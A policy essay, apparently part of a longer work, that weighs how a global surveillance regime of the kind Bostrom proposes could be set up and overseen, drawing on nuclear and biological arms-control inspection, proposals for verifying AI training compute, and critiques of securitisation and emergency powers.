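Countries that hold out can also demand large concessions for joining, because the system is much less useful without the last few countries. Bostrom expects such problems to delay some agreements for decades, and notes that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

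Bostrom would accept other safeguards if they worked almost perfectly, so a country might offer strict control of its laboratories instead of cameras in its homes. Its neighbours would then want proof that the controls worked, so somebody would still have to inspect the laboratories.

### A treaty, an agency or a superpower

Governments could sign a treaty and each run its own system. The closest existing model is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every member state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It binds even countries that never agreed to it, but it created no body of inspectors to check whether the laws work.

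An international agency could set common standards and send its own inspectors. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed such an authority for the United States. It would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes Baruch telling the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

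The remaining possibility is that one dominant power imposes the system on the rest, which Bostrom says would in theory be enough "in a sufficiently dire emergency". He adds that the capacity he has in mind need not work only through fully legitimate means. He does not recommend this, but he went further in an earlier paper. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point to his argument there that a country's decision to develop technology that could cause extinction, outside international control, would count as aggression and justify pre-emptively violating its sovereignty.

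| | Coverage | Legitimacy | Risk of abuse | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, with each country enforcing it | Countries that join, with uneven quality | Strongest where elected parliaments approve it | Each government may misuse its own system, but rivals survive | A country can withdraw |
| International agency | Countries that join, with more even quality | Depends on who votes and who pays | Powerful members may steer it, and its files cover many countries | A country can withdraw, but the agency keeps what it has learned |
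| Imposition by one power | Potentially everyone except that power | Weakest | No outside body can check the power in charge | Only if that power agrees or loses control |

A system imposed by a superpower would have the widest coverage of the options but would do worst in every other respect. Even its coverage would have a gap, because nobody would inspect the superpower's own weapons laboratories. Several countries also have nuclear weapons, and trying to impose the system on one of them could start the kind of war it was meant to make less likely.

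A treaty is the safest of the three for political freedom, but it leaves the hold-out problem unsolved. An agency falls between the other two. Bostrom warns that a single world authority would be a single point of failure, since a harmful ideology or special interest that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, a danger known as lock-in. He also thinks such an authority would be more remote from citizens than a national government and more likely to drift from what they want.

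### What nuclear inspectors can check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the world's most developed inspection system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors compare a plant's records of its material with their own measurements, put seals on containers and install cameras.

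Inspectors are looking for a fairly large quantity. The agency assumes that a first bomb might need 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Even so, measurement is difficult at big plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason the agency relies on cameras and seals as well as accounts.

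Before 1991, Iraq exploited another gap by running a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited only its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, and more than 140 countries have brought it into force. The inspection system costs roughly €150 million a year, and giving everyone in the world a surveillance tag would cost several thousand times as much. Most people in the inspected countries never notice the inspections.

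It has been weaker at dealing with countries that refuse to cooperate. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

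The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only where they choose to. Countries may tolerate that inequality when inspectors visit reactors, but they would probably object more strongly if some countries had to put cameras on their citizens and others did not.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. It also requires members to prevent such activity on their territory, which in principle covers private attackers. But it has no verification system or inspectors, only a support unit with a handful of staff. Members are supposed to report on their high-security laboratories every year, but many fail to do so.

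The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch violations but might expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to reconsider verification, among other subjects.

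The American objection was self-interested but had some technical basis. A biologist can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample within days, so there is no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold. Vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use the same fermenters. An inspector can check whether a laboratory's staff, equipment and records fit its stated purpose, but this takes judgement, and governments will dispute the result.

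Bostrom's argument depends most on worldwide enforcement in biology, the field where governments have agreed to the least of it. Countries that have not accepted routine inspection of their main laboratories are far from accepting foreign checks on how they watch every citizen. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, no member used that power in the first 25 years.

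### Counting chips

Proposals for international limits on AI borrow from nuclear inspection. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which developers must notify the European Commission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Under the earlier assumptions about training runs, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level, so the draft leaves a wide safety margin.

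Governments would have to monitor chip factories and sales, look for undeclared data centres, and check what the declared chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then choose chips at random and check whether the snapshots matched the developer's account.

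Random checks work well here because a large training run needs many chips. If a country has a million chips and an illegal run uses 10,000 of them, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. If one person in a million is plotting mass murder, inspectors would have to check about three million people for the same chance of finding even one plotter, and any plotters they missed would remain free.

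The method fails if the chips are hidden, so countries would still depend on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. The draft agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these would make dangerous work possible with a small number of chips. Enforcing that restriction would mean monitoring what certain researchers study. This monitoring would be far narrower than the freedom tag, but it would extend surveillance from equipment to scientific ideas.

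None of these limits is in force, and governments have so far agreed mainly to hold discussions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not require countries to apply it to national security. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but gave neither the power to inspect data centres.

### Security for whom?

Some scholars think governments need a different idea of security before they can cooperate on threats like these. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argued that national security is a poor guide to dangers that could destroy civilisation or cause extinction, and can make them worse. For example, a country that builds more weapons to protect itself may push its rivals to do the same. His alternative, "existential security", makes humankind's survival the goal. States and global political institutions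 would still be the main actors, and his means of protection include mutual restraint and resilience. Those measures suit a treaty between independent countries better than a world police force.

Lewis-Jones applies the idea to nuclear weapons and suggests that the great powers return to "common security", an arrangement in which rivals seek safety together instead of at each other's expense.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, accept that Sears raised an important question but worry about his answer. They draw on securitisation theory, according to which leaders can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow once an audience accepts someone's claim that an issue threatens survival. Making humanity the thing to be protected could extend such powers to the whole planet. Whoever speaks for humanity would also decide what it needs, and Hobson and Corry fear that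 this would be a "global security elite" working through the existing hierarchy of nations.

They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat, such as an army at the border, has a fairly direct path to harm and may go away. A risk is a condition that makes future harm possible, and the number of risks is almost unlimited. A government that treats every risk as a security matter could therefore keep finding reasons for new measures.

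Nuclear inspection partly supports their worry about hierarchy, since the five countries with the most privileges under the treaty are also the permanent members of the Security Council. But protecting everyone does not always require a new governing authority. During the Cold War, the World Health Organization coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union, though it had no power to command either. A defender of Sears can add that governments usually do too little about such dangers. According to the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked in his last paper why states fail to "securitize" existential threats to humanity.

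Their criticism applies much more strongly to Bostrom's surveillance proposal than to vaccination or an arms treaty, because a camera around everyone's neck would give officials far more power over people's politics than a vaccine campaign does.

### Who chose this remedy?

Cremer and Kemp object to how scholars arrived at such extreme proposals. They say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. It combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, the view that total well-being should be maximized, and the belief that the far future matters most. They doubt that many people hold all three views, yet supporters of the approach advise governments and the United Nations. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich donors. The Oxford institute where Bostrom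 worked had received over $14 million from one foundation.

The source of the money does not show that an argument is wrong. Bostrom's basic case for surveillance also does not depend on these unusual values, since almost everyone would want to prevent the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's people. The criticism is more effective against his claim that permanent technological stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, which is his reason for rejecting the main alternative. Cremer and Kemp think that this claim leaves him only a choice between dangerous inventions and universal surveillance, and that people with a different idea of a good future could stop developing the worst technologies.

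One reader of their work doubted that this would avoid the problem, arguing that China, Russia and the United States were unlikely to give up technologies with military and economic advantages unless something like global governance coordinated them. Cremer and Kemp's counterexample is the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed the research. But weather weapons had never been very useful, and a ban on something that could win a war or make a company rich would need much better verification.

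Bostrom's defenders also reply that Cremer and Kemp misread him, because he leaves the overall judgement open. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, answers that his intention matters less than who reads the work and how they perceive it. She cites his popular article in Aeon, which addresses anyone "in a position to influence the macroparameters of preventive policing". Critics should still describe his position accurately, but a scholar who writes for policymakers should expect some of them to skip the qualifications. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* also points out that concern for future generations doesn't commit anyone to mass surveillance.

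Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate proposals for reducing catastrophic risk, and the wider public to approve them. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements and that voters are often more cautious than their governments. Elected politicians can act rashly. The US Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and only one senator voted against it. An assembly that deliberates for several months might do better, but it could not respond to a weapon that appeared last week, so it would have to set the limits of emergency powers beforehand.

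### Evidence too dangerous to publish

If a government couldn't explain the danger without revealing how to make the weapon, it would have to ask the public, and other countries, to accept drastic measures on trust.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author, Howard Morland, objected to letting "a few designated 'experts'" declare subjects off limits, because secrecy protected the nuclear weapons establishment from criticism. Bostrom mentions this case in a note, along with the argument that a government that keeps citing secret information becomes dangerously unaccountable.

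The invasion of Iraq shows how badly secret evidence can mislead. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came largely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. Inspectors were in Iraq at the time and had found no such weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded the following month.

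Letting more people check the evidence would make a leak more likely. If each person who sees a recipe has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the risk of a leak is 14 per cent for a panel of 15 scientists and 87 per cent for a parliament of 200 members. Bostrom makes the general point that when many people can each release something on their own, one of them almost certainly will.

A small panel with members from rival countries would be a reasonable compromise. It could examine the evidence in secret and publish only its verdict. If American, Chinese and Indian scientists all said a danger was real, few people would suspect a trick by any one government. But the panel would be much less reassuring if all the governments that chose its members wanted more power over their own citizens.

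### When would the emergency end?

Emergency powers often outlast the events that justified them. An emergency that the United States declared in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, was still in force more than 45 years later. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a crisis by tightening control. They cite a study in which natural disasters killed more people where executives used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the disaster's severity and size. The powers may not have caused the deaths, because poor preparation may make governments more likely to use such powers and also lead to more deaths.

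An emergency caused by an easily made weapon would be unusually hard to end. Wars and epidemics can end, but published instructions for making the weapon would remain available. Unless someone invented a defence, officials could say every year, perhaps truthfully, that the danger was as great as before.

Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor, proposed in 2004 that a legislature should have to renew emergency powers every two months, by a larger majority each time, rising to 80 per cent. Just over a fifth of legislators could then end the powers by voting against renewal. In a worldwide system, the effect of disagreement would depend on whether powers expired unless renewed or continued until revoked. The UN Security Council set no expiry date when it imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, so any of its five permanent members could veto lifting them. Most of the sanctions lasted until 2003.

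With an expiry date, the surveillance would instead stop unless the members voted to continue it. This would be much safer for liberty, but if each permanent member had a veto, any one of them could end the whole system by refusing to renew it, so the hold-out problem would return at every vote.
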